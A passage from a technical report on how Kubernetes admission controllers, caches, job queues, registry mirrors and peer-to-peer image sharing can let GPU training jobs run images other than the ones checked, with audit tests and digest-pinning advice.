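Kyverno's code seems to match the first row. pkg.go.dev's *imageverifycache* (2025) shows that in version 1.14.0 a cache lookup takes a policy, a rule name and an image reference, and returns only whether an entry exists. If a job identifies its image by tag, Kyverno therefore has to get the digest from somewhere else. If it queries the registry at that point, the 2022 fault recurs, with up to an hour between the two lookups. The interface doesn't show what Kyverno does after it finds an entry, so an operator whose users submit tags should test that behavior.

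Connaisseur matches the second row. According to Connaisseur's *Caching*, the tool stores the resolved digest for each image reference, for 30 seconds by default. A job submitted just after a tag moves can get the previous image, but that image passed the check. Connaisseur also stores errors by default. If the security team signs an image just after Connaisseur refuses it, the researcher may have to wait up to 30 seconds before trying again.

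A result stored under a digest can still go out of date if the security team withdraws a signing key, changes the policy or finds a new vulnerability in the image. Kyverno stops using a stored result when the policy changes, but a change to a signature in the registry has no effect until the entry expires. A team that needs to block an image immediately should therefore change the policy instead of only deleting the signature.

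Copies of the same controller can also return different results. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a Kubewarden developer notes that each copy of Kubewarden's policy server has its own cache and contacts the registry separately. If a tag moves between those requests, two copies can hold results for different images under the same name, and the image a pod gets may depend on which copy handles the pod.

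Operators who want to turn off a cache need to check what the setting does, because a lifetime of 0 disables the cache in Connaisseur but restores the default of 60 minutes in Kyverno. Kyverno's setting for disabling the cache is `imageVerifyCacheEnabled`. Without a cache, admission is slower and more likely to reach a registry's rate limit. Submitting jobs with digests avoids the trade-off, because the cache keys then contain digests too.

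### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* lists no repeated tag lookup flaw among Kyverno's advisories for 2025 and 2026. Most concern leaked credentials, access across namespaces or crashes, but two kinds also matter for image checks. A 2025 flaw could make Kyverno skip rules that select namespaces by label, including rules that check signatures. Several 2026 advisories describe how Kyverno could send its own access token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then use the token to change webhook settings and turn off the image check.

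The closest match is in regclient, a registry client written in Go, which lacked the same comparison that the auditors described as missing in Kyverno. CIRCL's *GHSA-qv35-3gw6-8q4j* (2024) explains that a malicious registry could return a different digest for a pinned manifest without regclient detecting it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.1 in 2024, and it received a CVE number in January 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-24882* rates it 5.2 (medium), partly on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges. Programs that include an older copy of regclient may still have the flaw, even if their own advisories never mention it.

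The short list is only weak evidence that such faults are rare. A double lookup has no visible effect when the registry returns the same result both times, as it nearly always does. Ordinary tests use a non-malicious registry, so they would miss the fault. The automated tests that Ada Logics added to Kyverno in 2023 would also miss it, because they generate random pods and policy expressions but don't change the registry's results.

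### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can find a double lookup with a test registry that changes its response between requests. The test needs a spare cluster, a small programmable registry server, and two harmless images, A and B, of which only A has a valid signature.

1. The auditor configures the registry to return A for the first request for `test:v1` and B for every later request that uses the tag. Requests by digest always get the matching image.
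2. The auditor submits a pod that names `test:v1` and reads back the image field that the API server stored.
3. If the field contains A's digest, or the controller refused the pod, the controller passed this round. If it contains B's digest, the controller has the 2022 fault. If it still contains only the tag, the node will do its own lookup.
4. The auditor counts the requests for the tag in the registry's log. More than one calls for a look at the code, even if the stored digest was right.
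5. The auditor repeats the test with the change after the second request, then the third, and so on, and also with B before A. A controller might take the digest from its first lookup and the signature from a later one.

The registry should count HEAD requests as well as GET requests, because a controller that sends one of each for the same tag has made two lookups, and a hostile registry can answer them differently. A HEAD request returns only the headers, and Google's library takes the digest from a header that the registry wrote. For tags, the library doesn't compare this header with the manifest, because many registries fill it in wrongly.

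To test for the missing comparison, the auditor submits a pod with A's digest and has the registry return B's manifest. The controller should refuse the pod or leave A's digest in place. If it writes B's digest, it has the fault the auditors described in 2023. The registry should also send A's digest in the response header, in case the controller trusts the header instead of hashing the manifest.

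The Connaisseur fault needs to be tested under load. The user who reported it suggested submitting about 20 different images at once, together with other kinds of objects that contain image names. The auditor lists the correct digests and compares every stored pod with the list. All the images should be in one repository, so that a mixed-up digest produces a running pod instead of a "not found" error. Since the original fault was intermittent, one clean run doesn't prove much.

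To test the cache, the auditor submits a pod with a signed image, moves the tag to an unsigned image and submits the pod again before the stored result expires. The controller passes if it refuses the second pod or admits it with the old digest. If it admits the pod with the new digest, it has applied an old result to an unchecked image. The auditor has an hour to do this with Kyverno's default settings but only 30 seconds with Connaisseur's, so a script should move the tag and submit the pod. If the controller runs as several copies, the script should submit the pod many times, because a single request may reach a copy that has no stored result.

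## Queues, restarts and jobs spread over many nodes

A controller can pass all these tests and still leave one GPU job running several different images. A GPU job may wait days for hardware, lose it to more urgent work, and start again later on other nodes. If the job's pod template contains a digest, every pod gets the same image, including after a restart. If the controller instead adds a digest to each pod as Kubernetes creates it, each pod gets the image the tag pointed to at that moment.

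### Waits and restarts

Waiting times differ widely between clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) analyses ten days of jobs from autumn 2024 on a university cluster with 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that requested one GPU and two days for those that requested several. The cluster used Slurm rather than Kubernetes, but scarce GPUs cause queues under either scheduler.

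Large companies may have shorter queues but more restarts. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 28,000 jobs on a ByteDance cluster. A typical job waited about 100 seconds, and a few waited hours. Jobs with more than 100 GPUs usually started between two and eight times. One job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Hardware failures, slow machines and changed settings also cause restarts.

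Some jobs restart without anyone requesting it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 73 attempts in 12 chains of automatic retries, about six per chain, during pre-training on 504 GPUs. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 24-hour trace from Amazon's cloud with 127 preemptions (a preemption is when a job loses its machines to other work).

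*SAKURAONE* (2026) found that, on a cluster used for developing language models, jobs on 17 or more nodes accounted for 3.3% of jobs but 73.3% of GPU time.

### One digest per job or one per pod

If nothing pins the image, each node resolves the tag separately. In a 2018 article for the security company Tigera, Adrian Mouat showed three versions of a web application running in one group of supposedly identical pods, because each node had kept a different old copy. Making every node contact the registry prevents it from using an old copy, but nodes can still get different images if someone pushes to the tag during the rollout. It also adds lookups. According to Kubernetes, under the pull policy `Always` the runtime resolves the tag every time a container starts, so a container that crashes inside an existing pod can restart with a different image.

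Pinning prevents this, but its effect on a queued job depends on where the digest is written. Kueue, an open-source queueing system for Kubernetes, holds a Job by suspending it. Kueue's *Troubleshooting Jobs* explains that Kubernetes creates no pods for a suspended Job. If Kueue preempts a running Job, Kubernetes deletes its pods and creates new ones from the same template when the Job resumes.

The image name in the template stays the same while a job is queued. Kubernetes (2026) describes a feature, on by default since version 1.36, that lets a queue controller change a suspended Job's CPU, memory and GPU requests but not its image field. The announcement's example is a queued training job whose image has a tag and no digest, so the tag could point to a different image by the time the job starts.

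Suppose the laboratory submits its 64-node job through Kueue on Monday. The tag `v12` points to build A at first, and colleagues later move it to B and then C.

| Time | Event | Digest in the template | Digest added to each pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Kueue holds the job | Template gets A's digest | Template keeps `v12` |
| Monday 15:00 | `v12` moves to B | No effect | No pods exist yet |
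| Monday 22:00 | The job starts | 64 pods run A | 64 pods run B |
| Tuesday 09:00 | `v12` moves to C | No effect | Running pods keep B |
| Tuesday 11:00 | One node fails and Kubernetes replaces its pod | New pod runs A | New pod runs C, the other 63 run B |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Kueue preempts the job | Template keeps A's digest | Template keeps `v12` |
| Tuesday 20:00 | The job resumes | 64 pods run A | 64 pods run C |

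In the last column, the job runs two builds that the security team never reviewed, and for three hours it runs both at once. A rule that requires digests in pods would accept all of these pods.

Elastic jobs, which add workers when GPUs are idle and remove them when other work needs the GPUs, create pods even more often. Each expansion resolves the tag again unless the template specifies a digest, which ensures that new workers run the same image as the old ones.

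A signature check on each pod would refuse B at 22:00 if nobody had signed it. That is safe, but the job would have waited 12 hours and reserved 64 nodes for nothing. Kueue's *Workload* describes an optional feature that evicts a job whose pods don't become ready and returns it to the queue, with a longer delay after each attempt. A job with a refused image could go through this several times before anyone looked at the error. By default, Sigstore's policy-controller checks Deployments and similar objects as well as pods, so that users learn of a refusal when they submit the object.

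Connaisseur also rewrites templates by default, though its *Resource Validation Mode* has a `podsOnly` setting. When Connaisseur has already checked a template, its *automatic child approval* lets it accept the resulting pods without checking signatures again. It first retrieves the parent object from the API server and accepts only the images listed there.

Pinning templates at admission causes trouble for teams that keep their job files in Git and use a program to apply them repeatedly. In the policy-controller GitHub issue *Verify only pods*, dszakallas describes what happens with Flux, one such program. If the tag in a file has moved since Flux last applied it, the webhook produces a new digest. For a Job, the API server rejects the change because the image in an existing Job's template can't change. For a Deployment, the API server accepts the change and Kubernetes replaces the running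 pods, so every moved tag triggers a new release.

The issue is a request for an option to check only pods, on the grounds that this wouldn't weaken the cluster's integrity because each pod would still be checked. That holds for signatures, but pods of one job could then run different signed images. Putting the digest in the Git file solves both problems, since the webhook then has nothing to resolve.

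Turning on template pinning can also cause problems for jobs already in the queue. Kueue starts a job by updating it, and if the webhook handles updates, it may try to add a digest to the old template. The API server would reject that change too, and the job would stay suspended until someone resubmitted it.

### Job types with templates in other places

Many training jobs use custom Kubernetes types with their own controllers. JobSet groups several Jobs into one, PyTorchJob runs distributed PyTorch training, and RayCluster runs the workers of Ray, a system for distributed Python programs. Kueue can queue all three. Each type stores its pod templates in a different place, and a webhook can pin the images in those templates only if it is written to look there.

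The k8s-digester webhook handles a fixed list of types. According to Digester's *Recommendations*, the list includes pods, Jobs, Deployments and other built-in types, but none of these three. The table shows the result for a webhook with such a list.

| Type | Location of the pod template | What its controller creates | The webhook resolves the tag once per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | `spec.template` | Pods | Job |
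| JobSet | `spec.replicatedJobs[].template.spec.template` | Jobs | Child Job |
| PyTorchJob | `spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs`, one template for each role | Pods | Pod |
| RayCluster | `spec.headGroupSpec.template` and `spec.workerGroupSpecs[].template` | Pods | Pod |

The webhook still pins every pod eventually, so an operator who checks a pod's image field will see a digest and may think the whole job is consistent.

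The webhook recognises a JobSet's child Jobs, so all the pods of one child Job share a digest, but two child Jobs can have different ones. Alauda, a Kubernetes platform vendor, notes in its documentation that each replica in a JobSet group is a separate Job. A training run with one leader and four worker replicas would therefore need five tag lookups. According to JobSet's *Failure Policy*, a failure by default restarts the entire JobSet by recreating its child Jobs. Each restart therefore resolves the tag again. JobSet's `InPlaceRestart` strategy restarts the containers instead, so the pods keep their digests.

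Kyverno's older policies extend a rule written for pods to the built-in types that create them. Kyverno's *Auto-Gen Rules* explains that an operator can add a custom type by name, such as CloneSet, a replacement for Deployment. The generated rules for most types look for containers under `spec.template.spec`. None of the three custom types uses that path, so they probably need their own rules. Kyverno also doesn't extend a rule that changes pods with a JSON patch, a common format for such edits. In these cases, it still applies the original rule to each pod.

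When k8s-digester runs on files before submission, it looks for containers and init containers only in `spec` and `spec.template.spec`, whatever the object's type. It would miss the templates in a JobSet or a CronJob, the built-in type for scheduled work. A team that runs nightly evaluations as CronJobs could wrongly believe it had pinned their images.

The most reliable fix is to write the digest into every template of the custom object before submission, since the controllers copy the image name unchanged into the Jobs or pods they create. The operator can then use a built-in CEL rule to refuse objects that still have tags. For the main containers of a JobSet, the expression is:

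```
object.spec.replicatedJobs.all(r,
  r.template.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
    c.image.matches('@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$')))
```

Init containers need a similar expression. The researcher gets the error at submission, before the job enters the queue.

### When workers run different images

In the example, 63 workers are running build B on Tuesday morning and one is running build C. If the builds differ only in timestamps, the mismatch doesn't affect the job. If they contain incompatible versions of a library, the job will probably crash or hang soon after the new worker joins.

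Studies of bugs in training software suggest what errors mixed images might cause, although they cover faults in general and not mixed images specifically. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) attributes most incompatibilities with outside libraries to new versions of PyTorch. In one case, developers renamed a class and changed a function's arguments without updating all the code that used them, causing errors at run time. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) includes bugs in which nodes hold pieces of a tensor, a large array of numbers, with mismatched dimensions. Such failures waste GPU time, but people at least notice them.

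A difference that doesn't stop the job is harder to find. In data-parallel training, each worker has a copy of the model and processes different data. The workers then average their gradients, which indicate how to change the weights, and each applies the average to its own copy. The copies stay identical only if every worker applies it in the same way. The study of distributed frameworks describes a bug in DeepSpeed, a training library, in which two steps ran in the wrong order and the optimizer kept using a default learning rate. If build C fixed a bug like this, the new worker would change its weights by a different amount from the other 63, and its copy would drift from theirs.

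Bugs of this kind exist in widely used software. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two of NVIDIA's training libraries and found three more in their latest stable releases. The bugs caused no crashes, but some lowered model accuracy. A colleague who rebuilds the training image to fix such a bug would create the mixture described here.

The usual progress charts might not reveal that workers are running different images. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that averages across workers can hide disagreement between them, and proposes comparing each worker's loss and gradients before averaging. With 64 workers, one worker's gradient makes up less than 2% of the average. A lasting disagreement would be a good reason to compare the workers' image digests, but agreement doesn't prove that the images match.

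Mixed images also make a result hard to reproduce. If the run resumes on build C after the preemption, the final model comes from a sequence of builds that the job description doesn't record.

Pinning the image doesn't fix the versions of software that a job installs when it starts. At ByteDance, engineers install some packages at startup because they change often or depend on the type of GPU. If the installation command doesn't specify versions, a worker that starts later can get a newer package, just as it can get a newer image from a tag. Li and colleagues save the packages that one worker installs in the first run and reuse them for the other workers and for later restarts. They did this for speed, but it also keeps the workers consistent. Anyone who can alter the saved copy could still change the software on every worker.

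### Why one altered worker is enough

An attacker can steal a model without controlling most of the workers in a job. In plain data-parallel training, every worker holds all the weights. Larger models are split across workers, but the workers exchange pieces during training and load saved checkpoints from shared storage. In the training systems Li and colleagues describe, nodes fetch checkpoints over the network, and the checkpoint for a model with 25 billion parameters can be 400 GB. If a worker's storage credential gives access to the whole checkpoint, malware on that worker can read all of it.

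The worker may also have credentials for the training data, the experiment log and the Kubernetes API, which can remain useful to the attacker after the job ends. An altered worker can affect the final model without changing the other workers' images, because they include its false gradients in their averages.

The job may continue normally throughout, just as the malicious KICS image continued to scan files. Operators can reduce the damage by limiting each worker's credentials and blocking connections to outside addresses. Network monitoring should reveal a 400 GB transfer, but it may miss the theft of a password, which is only a few bytes long.

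### The chance that a tag moves in time

A simple model roughly estimates the risk from routine pushes. Suppose a tag moves at random, on average r times a day, and T days pass between the lookup whose image was checked and the lookup that decides which image runs. The chance that the tag moves at least once in that time is 1 − exp(−rT).

With the laboratory's 12-hour wait and a tag that moves every 30 days on average, rT is 1/60 and the chance that the tag moves during the wait is about 1.7%. For 100 independent jobs like this, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − exp(−100/60), or about 81%. The table gives other cases.

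| Time between the two lookups | One move in 30 days | One move in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds, the typical wait at ByteDance | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| 12 hours, the laboratory's wait | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 days, the university's median wait for several GPUs | 6.4% | 25% |
| 15 days, a pod replaced halfway through a month's run | 39% | 88% |

In these figures, long runs add far more risk than long queues. A company with short queues has almost no risk when a job first starts, but if it pins each pod separately, a replacement pod two weeks later may well get a different image.

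The calculation assumes that moves are independent, that their average rate stays constant, that each one brings a different image, and that both lookups query the same registry. Real pushes cluster in working hours, so the risk is lower than calculated for an overnight gap and higher for a daytime one. A scheduled weekly rebuild isn't random, and it affects every gap that includes the scheduled time. The calculation also assumes that the 100 jobs are independent. If they all wait on the same night with the same tag, there is a 1.7% chance that a push affects all of them, and otherwise none are affected. The expected number of affected jobs is about 1.7 whether or not the jobs are independent.

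The calculation is different for an attack, because the attacker chooses when to move the tag and may restore it soon after. Suppose a cluster resolves a public tag 50 times a day, evenly spread, and the malicious image is available for 83 minutes, as some reports said of KICS. The expected number of malicious lookups is 50 × 83/1,440, or about 2.9. With Checkmarx's shorter window of 28 minutes, it is about 1.

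Lookups on a GPU cluster aren't evenly spread, though. If all 50 come from one job that starts 50 pods at the same moment, the expected number of affected lookups is still 2.9, but the chance that any are affected is 83/1,440, or 5.8%, if the start time is random. A hit would affect every pod. Restarts raise the chance again. The ByteDance job with 26 startups in 21 hours started about once every 48 minutes, so if it resolved a tag at each start, an 83-minute attack on that tag would probably have affected at least one startup. With a digest in the template, only the lookup at submission would have been exposed.

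Both figures hold only if the lookups reach the registry where the attacker moved the tag and someone notices quickly. Docker was monitoring the KICS repository, but a malicious image in a laboratory's own registry might stay there for weeks.

### Inference services that grow

An inference service, which answers requests with a trained model, can run for months on one Deployment. An autoscaler adds replicas (identical pods) when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. A new replica may be the first to resolve the tag in weeks. If a tag moves once every 30 days on average, there is about a 50% chance that it will move within three weeks of the review.

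If the Deployment identifies its image only by tag, old and new replicas can then run different code behind the same address. Two users who send the same request may get answers from different versions, and an engineer who tests the service may reach only the old one. When traffic falls and the autoscaler removes pods, the problem can disappear before anyone investigates. In a Deployment that Kueue manages, replicas can also start at different times because Kueue queues each pod separately.

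When the Deployment's template contains a digest, the autoscaler changes the number of pods but not the image they run. Knative, a system for services that scale automatically, resolves the tag to a digest itself. Its *Enabling tag to digest resolution* explains that this happens when a user creates a revision, a fixed version of the service. Later replicas of that revision use the same digest. Knative's controller needs registry access to resolve the tag, and Red Hat's *Resolving image tags to digests* describes the extra credentials that a private registry may require.

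After a publisher signs a new image for a tag, a controller may no longer find valid signature data for the old digest and may refuse a request to scale up a service pinned to it. Connaisseur's *Automatic Unchanged Approval* describes an option to approve any update that leaves the image references unchanged. This keeps the service available when traffic rises, but it also allows more replicas of an image to start after the security team has withdrawn its approval. A team that uses the option needs another way to stop a bad image, such as changing the Deployment directly.

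If an engineer rolls a service back through the Deployment's history, Kubernetes restores the earlier template, including its digest. But if they reapply an old file that contains only the tag `v1`, the webhook resolves the tag again. Digester recommends saving the file with its digest at the first deployment. Using that saved file also gives every cluster the same image, even if one cluster receives it days after the others.

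## Registry mirrors and pull-through caches

A job can run an unchecked image even if it starts right after the check and its tag hasn't moved in between. The admission controller may look up the tag at the original registry (the origin) while the node looks it up at a mirror, a server with copies of the origin's images. If the mirror's copy is out of date, the two lookups return different images without any fault or attack. Many mirrors are pull-through caches, which fetch an image from the origin when a client first requests it and keep a copy for later requests.

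### Why GPU clusters use mirrors

Image size is one reason to use a pull-through cache. If 64 nodes each pull a 10 GB training image from the origin, they transfer 640 GB. With a cache in the data centre, 10 GB crosses the outside connection and the nodes pull their copies over the internal network. *Registry as a pull through cache*, from the open-source registry project Distribution, notes that a single cache avoids duplicate downloads when several clients request an image at once, but a group of caches doesn't.

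Public registries also limit downloads and have outages. In *Spegel*, a talk about the mirroring tool of the same name, Laine adds that external traffic increases the cloud bill and that Quay has removed images from its public registry. *Configure Proxy Cache*, from Harbor, another open-source registry project, recommends a cache for clusters with little or no internet access. A laboratory may restrict a cluster's access in this way to make it harder for malware on the nodes to send out model weights.

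Some operators have a mirror without setting one up, because certain cloud providers cache public images automatically, according to Kubernetes.

### How a pull reaches the mirror

containerd's *Registry Configuration* describes how an operator redirects pulls with a file on each node. For the laboratory's registry, the file could be `/etc/containerd/certs.d/registry.lab.example/hosts.toml`, with this content:

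```toml
server = "https://registry.lab.example"

[host."https://mirror.lab.example"]
  capabilities = ["pull", "resolve"]
```

When a pod names `registry.lab.example/train:v12`, containerd sends its first request to this address:

```
https://mirror.lab.example/v2/train/manifests/v12?ns=registry.lab.example
```

The last part is the original registry's name, which a mirror of several registries needs. The pod's image name stays the same, so the job doesn't show the redirection. An admission controller normally contacts registries with its own client and doesn't read the nodes' containerd files, so it queries the origin.

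In the next example, the laboratory's mirror trusts its copy of a tag for 24 hours. The job starts one minute after its check.

| Time | Event | `v12` at the origin | `v12` at the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 20:00 | The mirror fetches `v12` for another job | Build A | Build A |
| Monday 08:00 | A developer pushes a security fix | Build B | Build A |
| Monday 09:00 | The security team approves build B | Build B | Build A |
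| Monday 10:00 | The admission controller checks the job at the origin | Build B | Build A |
| Monday 10:01 | 64 nodes pull from the mirror | Build B | Build A |

All 64 nodes run build A, which still has the vulnerability.

Some nodes could also run build B. containerd tries the listed mirrors in order and then falls back to the origin. If five nodes can't reach the mirror, they get build B while the other 59 get build A. An operator can prevent this by setting `server` to the mirror's address, but then those five nodes can't pull the image.

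Harbor and ECR, Amazon's registry service, normally have users put the cache's address in the image name, as in `harbor.lab.example/cache/train:v12`. The controller and the node then both query the cache, but still at different times. The cache must also supply any signatures that the controller checks. According to AWS's *Amazon ECR Pull Through Cache Now Supports Referrer Discovery and Sync* (2026), ECR's cache didn't fetch signatures from the origin until April 2026, and users had to do so themselves. Before then, a policy that required signatures could have refused a properly signed image because its signature was missing from the cache.

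### What a cache does with a tag

Distribution's cache contacts the origin on every pull by tag, and Docker describes the same behaviour in its guide to mirroring Docker Hub. The code for version 2.8.3, in Debian's *proxytagservice.go*, works like this:

1. The cache asks the origin which digest the tag points to.
2. If this succeeds, the cache records the digest and returns it to the client.
3. If it fails, the cache returns the digest it recorded last time.

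A comment in the code describes the last step as a fallback for when the origin is unavailable, but the code treats every error the same way, including a "not found" response for the tag. If a publisher deletes a malicious tag, the cache can therefore keep resolving the tag to the malicious image until the cache removes its copy.

Distribution's example configuration contains `ttl: 168h`, so the cache keeps content for seven days. This setting doesn't let the cache skip the check on a tag. A copy of the source code hosted by TrueCloudLab contains the same value.

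Harbor also checks each request with the origin. It sends a HEAD request, which Docker Hub doesn't count towards its rate limit, and downloads the image only if it has changed. According to AWS's *Sync an upstream registry with an Amazon ECR private registry*, ECR serves its copy without contacting the origin if it has checked the image within the past 24 hours.

| Cache | Checks a tag with the origin | Origin unreachable | Image deleted at the origin | Removes old copies |
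|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | At every pull by tag | Serves its last copy | Probably serves its last copy | After seven days in the example, if the operator allows deletion |
| Harbor | At every request | Serves its last copy | Serves nothing | Under a seven-day retention policy by default |
| Amazon ECR | At a pull, if the last check is over 24 hours old | Serves its last copy | Probably serves its last copy | Not by default |

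While the origin is reachable, a node that uses Distribution or Harbor gets the same digest for a tag as it would get from the origin directly. With ECR, the digest can be up to a day out of date even when everything works.

A stale copy can also change which pushes cause a mismatch between the image checked and the image run. The laboratory's job passes its check at 10:00 and starts at 22:00. If ECR last contacted the origin at 23:00 the previous evening, the nodes get the image the tag pointed to then, eleven hours before the check. A push at 08:00 therefore causes a mismatch, while a push at 15:00 has no effect on this job.

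All three caches serve an old copy during an outage. This keeps jobs running, but it also lets an attacker who can block the cache's connection to the origin keep a vulnerable image in use without altering any image or tag.

### What changes with a digest

When a node requests a manifest by digest, the age of a cached copy doesn't matter, because the node hashes what it receives and compares the result with the digest. The cache serves the manifest if it has it and otherwise fetches it from the origin.

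If Monday's job had specified build B's digest, the mirror, which had stored only build A, would have fetched build B from the origin. All 64 nodes would have run the approved image. If the origin had been down, the pull would have failed, but no node would have started build A.

This also works for clusters with both x86 and Grace nodes if the cache has the whole image index. When a client pulls an index through ECR, ECR fetches every image the index lists, but a client that requests one platform's manifest by digest gets only that image.

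A job pinned to a digest can still fail if the cache won't serve images that have been deleted from the origin. Harbor doesn't serve a cached image once it is gone from the origin, and its documentation lists no exception for digests. A replacement node might therefore be unable to pull an image that Harbor still stores. Before deleting old images from the origin, operators should test whether their cache serves an image after it has been deleted there.

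### Permission to resolve tags in containerd

The `capabilities` line in containerd's file sets what a node may use a mirror for. `pull` lets the node download manifests and layers from the mirror, and `resolve` also lets it use the mirror to look up which digest a tag points to. containerd's documentation recommends both for a private mirror but only `pull` for a public one.

The documentation's reason is that resolving a tag is "a trusted operation", and it warns that a public mirror should never do it. The node cannot verify that the digest a mirror returns is the one the tag points to.

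In containerd's example, a node has a public mirror with the `pull` permission and an internal mirror with both `pull` and `resolve`. containerd looks up a tag's digest on the internal mirror, or at the origin if that fails. It can then download the manifest and layers from the public mirror by digest, so a hostile public mirror can't replace them.

Trusting a private mirror doesn't make its tags current, as Monday's job shows. An operator can limit the private mirror to `pull` too, so that nodes resolve tags at the origin but still download the large layers from the mirror. This requires a working connection from every node to the origin, which a cluster without internet access may not have. The tag can also still change during the 12 hours between the check and the start of a queued job, so pinning is still the better fix.

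An encrypted connection to the mirror also matters more for tags than for digests. containerd's `skip_verify` setting turns off the check of a mirror's certificate, and the documentation reserves it mainly for testing. If an operator leaves it on for a mirror that resolves tags, an attacker on the network could impersonate the mirror and choose the digests it returns.

### Digest mirrors and tag mirrors in OpenShift

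OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, has one type of object, *ImageDigestMirrorSet*, for mirrors used by pods that name an image by digest, and another, *ImageTagMirrorSet*, for mirrors used by pods that name it by tag. Red Hat says it separates them because a pull by tag can return different images depending on which server the node contacts. The older *ImageContentPolicy* object has an `allowMirrorByTags` setting that is off by default for the same reason.

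Red Hat's *Make mirror-by-digest-only option configurable through ImageContentSourcePolicy* is a feature request about clusters cut off from the internet, where some applications couldn't use the mirrors because they didn't use digests. OpenShift's digest-only rule is stricter than containerd's `pull` permission. A containerd node can resolve a tag at the origin and then download the layers from a pull-only mirror, but an OpenShift node uses a digest mirror only if the pod itself contains the digest.

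Tag mirrors in OpenShift can also give inconsistent results. By default, a node falls back to the original registry if every mirror fails, though an operator can forbid this with `mirrorSourcePolicy`. Red Hat describes the order of mirrors as a preference and warns that a node may contact some of them in parallel. If two mirrors have different images under the tag `v12`, an operator can't be sure which image a node will get.

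Adding a tag mirror may also interrupt training. According to OpenShift 4.16 documentation quoted in a Red Hat bug report, changing the mirror settings makes OpenShift drain the affected nodes, which moves their pods elsewhere. Adding a digest-only mirror is one of the exceptions.

### Spegel and tags from other nodes

Nodes can also fetch images from each other. Spegel runs a small registry on each node, which serves images from containerd's own storage and advertises them to the other nodes. RKE2, a Kubernetes distribution, includes Spegel but leaves it off by default.

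When a new node needs `train:v12`, containerd queries Spegel before any outside registry. Spegel finds another node that advertises the tag, and that node returns the digest it has stored for it. containerd then downloads the image by this digest and verifies it, without checking whether `v12` has moved at the origin registry. Spegel's *FAQ* warns that a node can get an old image this way even under the pull policy `Always`.

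In the laboratory's original example, the 56 nodes without a copy would have fetched the approved build. With Spegel, they could instead fetch the earlier build from the other eight nodes, and the whole job could run that build.

Network speed can affect which server resolves a tag. The settings for Spegel's installation package, as published by Chainguard, turn on tag resolution by default and limit the search for another node to 20 milliseconds. If the search fails, containerd tries its next server. Gardener's *0043 spegel registry support in the registry cache extension*, a proposal from a project that manages Kubernetes clusters, lists Spegel first, then a registry cache, then Docker Hub as the fallback. On such a cluster, a tag's digest could come from any of the three.

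RKE2's *Embedded Registry Mirror* explains that RKE2 never takes the tag `latest` from other nodes, because that tag changes so often. Version tags such as `v12` don't get this protection. Operators who install Spegel themselves can turn off tag resolution for some or all tags, but a node that has no copy of the image then needs another server to resolve those tags.

Spegel's preferred solution is to run k8s-digester as well, so that nodes request images by digest. Its FAQ recommends restricting k8s-digester to pods so that each new pod gets the tag's current digest. This suits a web service that should pick up new versions, but it would again let pods in the same training job run different images, which a digest in the job's template prevents. If k8s-digester fails, the FAQ's configuration also admits pods with their tags unchanged, and Spegel then resolves those tags from other nodes.

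Spegel's developers say they focus on home labs and individual contributors, and they don't guarantee support. A laboratory that wants to use it on a large cluster may be better off with a packaged version such as RKE2's.

### One compromised node

With Spegel, an attacker who controls one node can change the image that other nodes run. The attacker imports a malicious image into that node's containerd storage and names it `registry.lab.example/train:v12`. Spegel advertises the name, and another node that pulls the tag can receive the malicious image's digest. The content it downloads matches that digest, so digest verification passes.

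The attacker doesn't need permission to push to the registry, and the tag there never moves. RKE2's documentation warns about this attack and recommends digests where image integrity matters. RKE2 nodes authenticate each other with a shared key and certificates, which keep outsiders off the network but don't stop a compromised node. The documentation also advises against using the feature on clusters where some nodes are less trusted.

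Sharing between nodes can expose private images as well. A node that used a password to pull an image will serve that image to nodes that don't have the password. If a laboratory packages model weights in images, an attacker on any node in the sharing network could copy the weights.

Dragonfly, another peer-to-peer system, distributes both container images and AI models. Qi, in *Dragonfly Security Self-Assessment*, describes a download in these steps:

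1. The node's Dragonfly client registers the download with a central scheduler.
2. If no node has the file yet, a designated seed peer fetches it from the registry and divides it into pieces.
3. The client downloads pieces from the seed peer or other nodes, as the scheduler directs.
4. It verifies each piece with a hash function called BLAKE3 and joins the pieces together.

Dragonfly nodes usually don't get tags from each other. The example in Dragonfly's *HTTP Proxy Mode* and Dragonfly's sample settings both send only requests that match `blobs/sha256` through the peer-to-peer network. Layer requests match this pattern, but a tag lookup has `manifests` in its address, so it goes to the registry. With this setup, Dragonfly is similar to a containerd mirror that has only the `pull` permission.

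In older versions, a compromised node could still read and write arbitrary files on other nodes, which could allow it to run code there. Płatek and Alws (2023) reported this flaw in *DragonFly2 Security Assessment* as one of 19 problems, five of them high severity. Pinning doesn't protect against this flaw, because the attacker could alter the software that checks the digest.

They also found that Dragonfly checked pieces with MD5, a hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59354* (2025) describes how an attacker could prepare a harmless and a malicious image with the same MD5 hash and deliver the malicious one to another user. Dragonfly fixed this in version 2.1.0. For a pinned container image, the attack should fail even in older versions if the runtime checks the assembled layers with SHA-256. Other files, such as model weights,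 may have no second check.

Qi says the project has had no known security issues, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. The *Dragonfly TAG-Security Security Assessment*, which CNCF TAG Security wrote for the foundation that hosts Dragonfly, calls the design brittle because a compromise of one component isn't well contained, and it recommends a follow-up audit.

### Removing a malicious image from caches

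After the KICS attack in April 2026, Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) told users to delete the malicious digests from local caches, build machines, pull-through registries and mirrors. Pulling the restored tag adds the good image and points the tag at it, but leaves the malicious manifest in storage under its own digest. A job pinned to that digest can still get the malicious image from the cache, even though Docker Hub no longer serves it.

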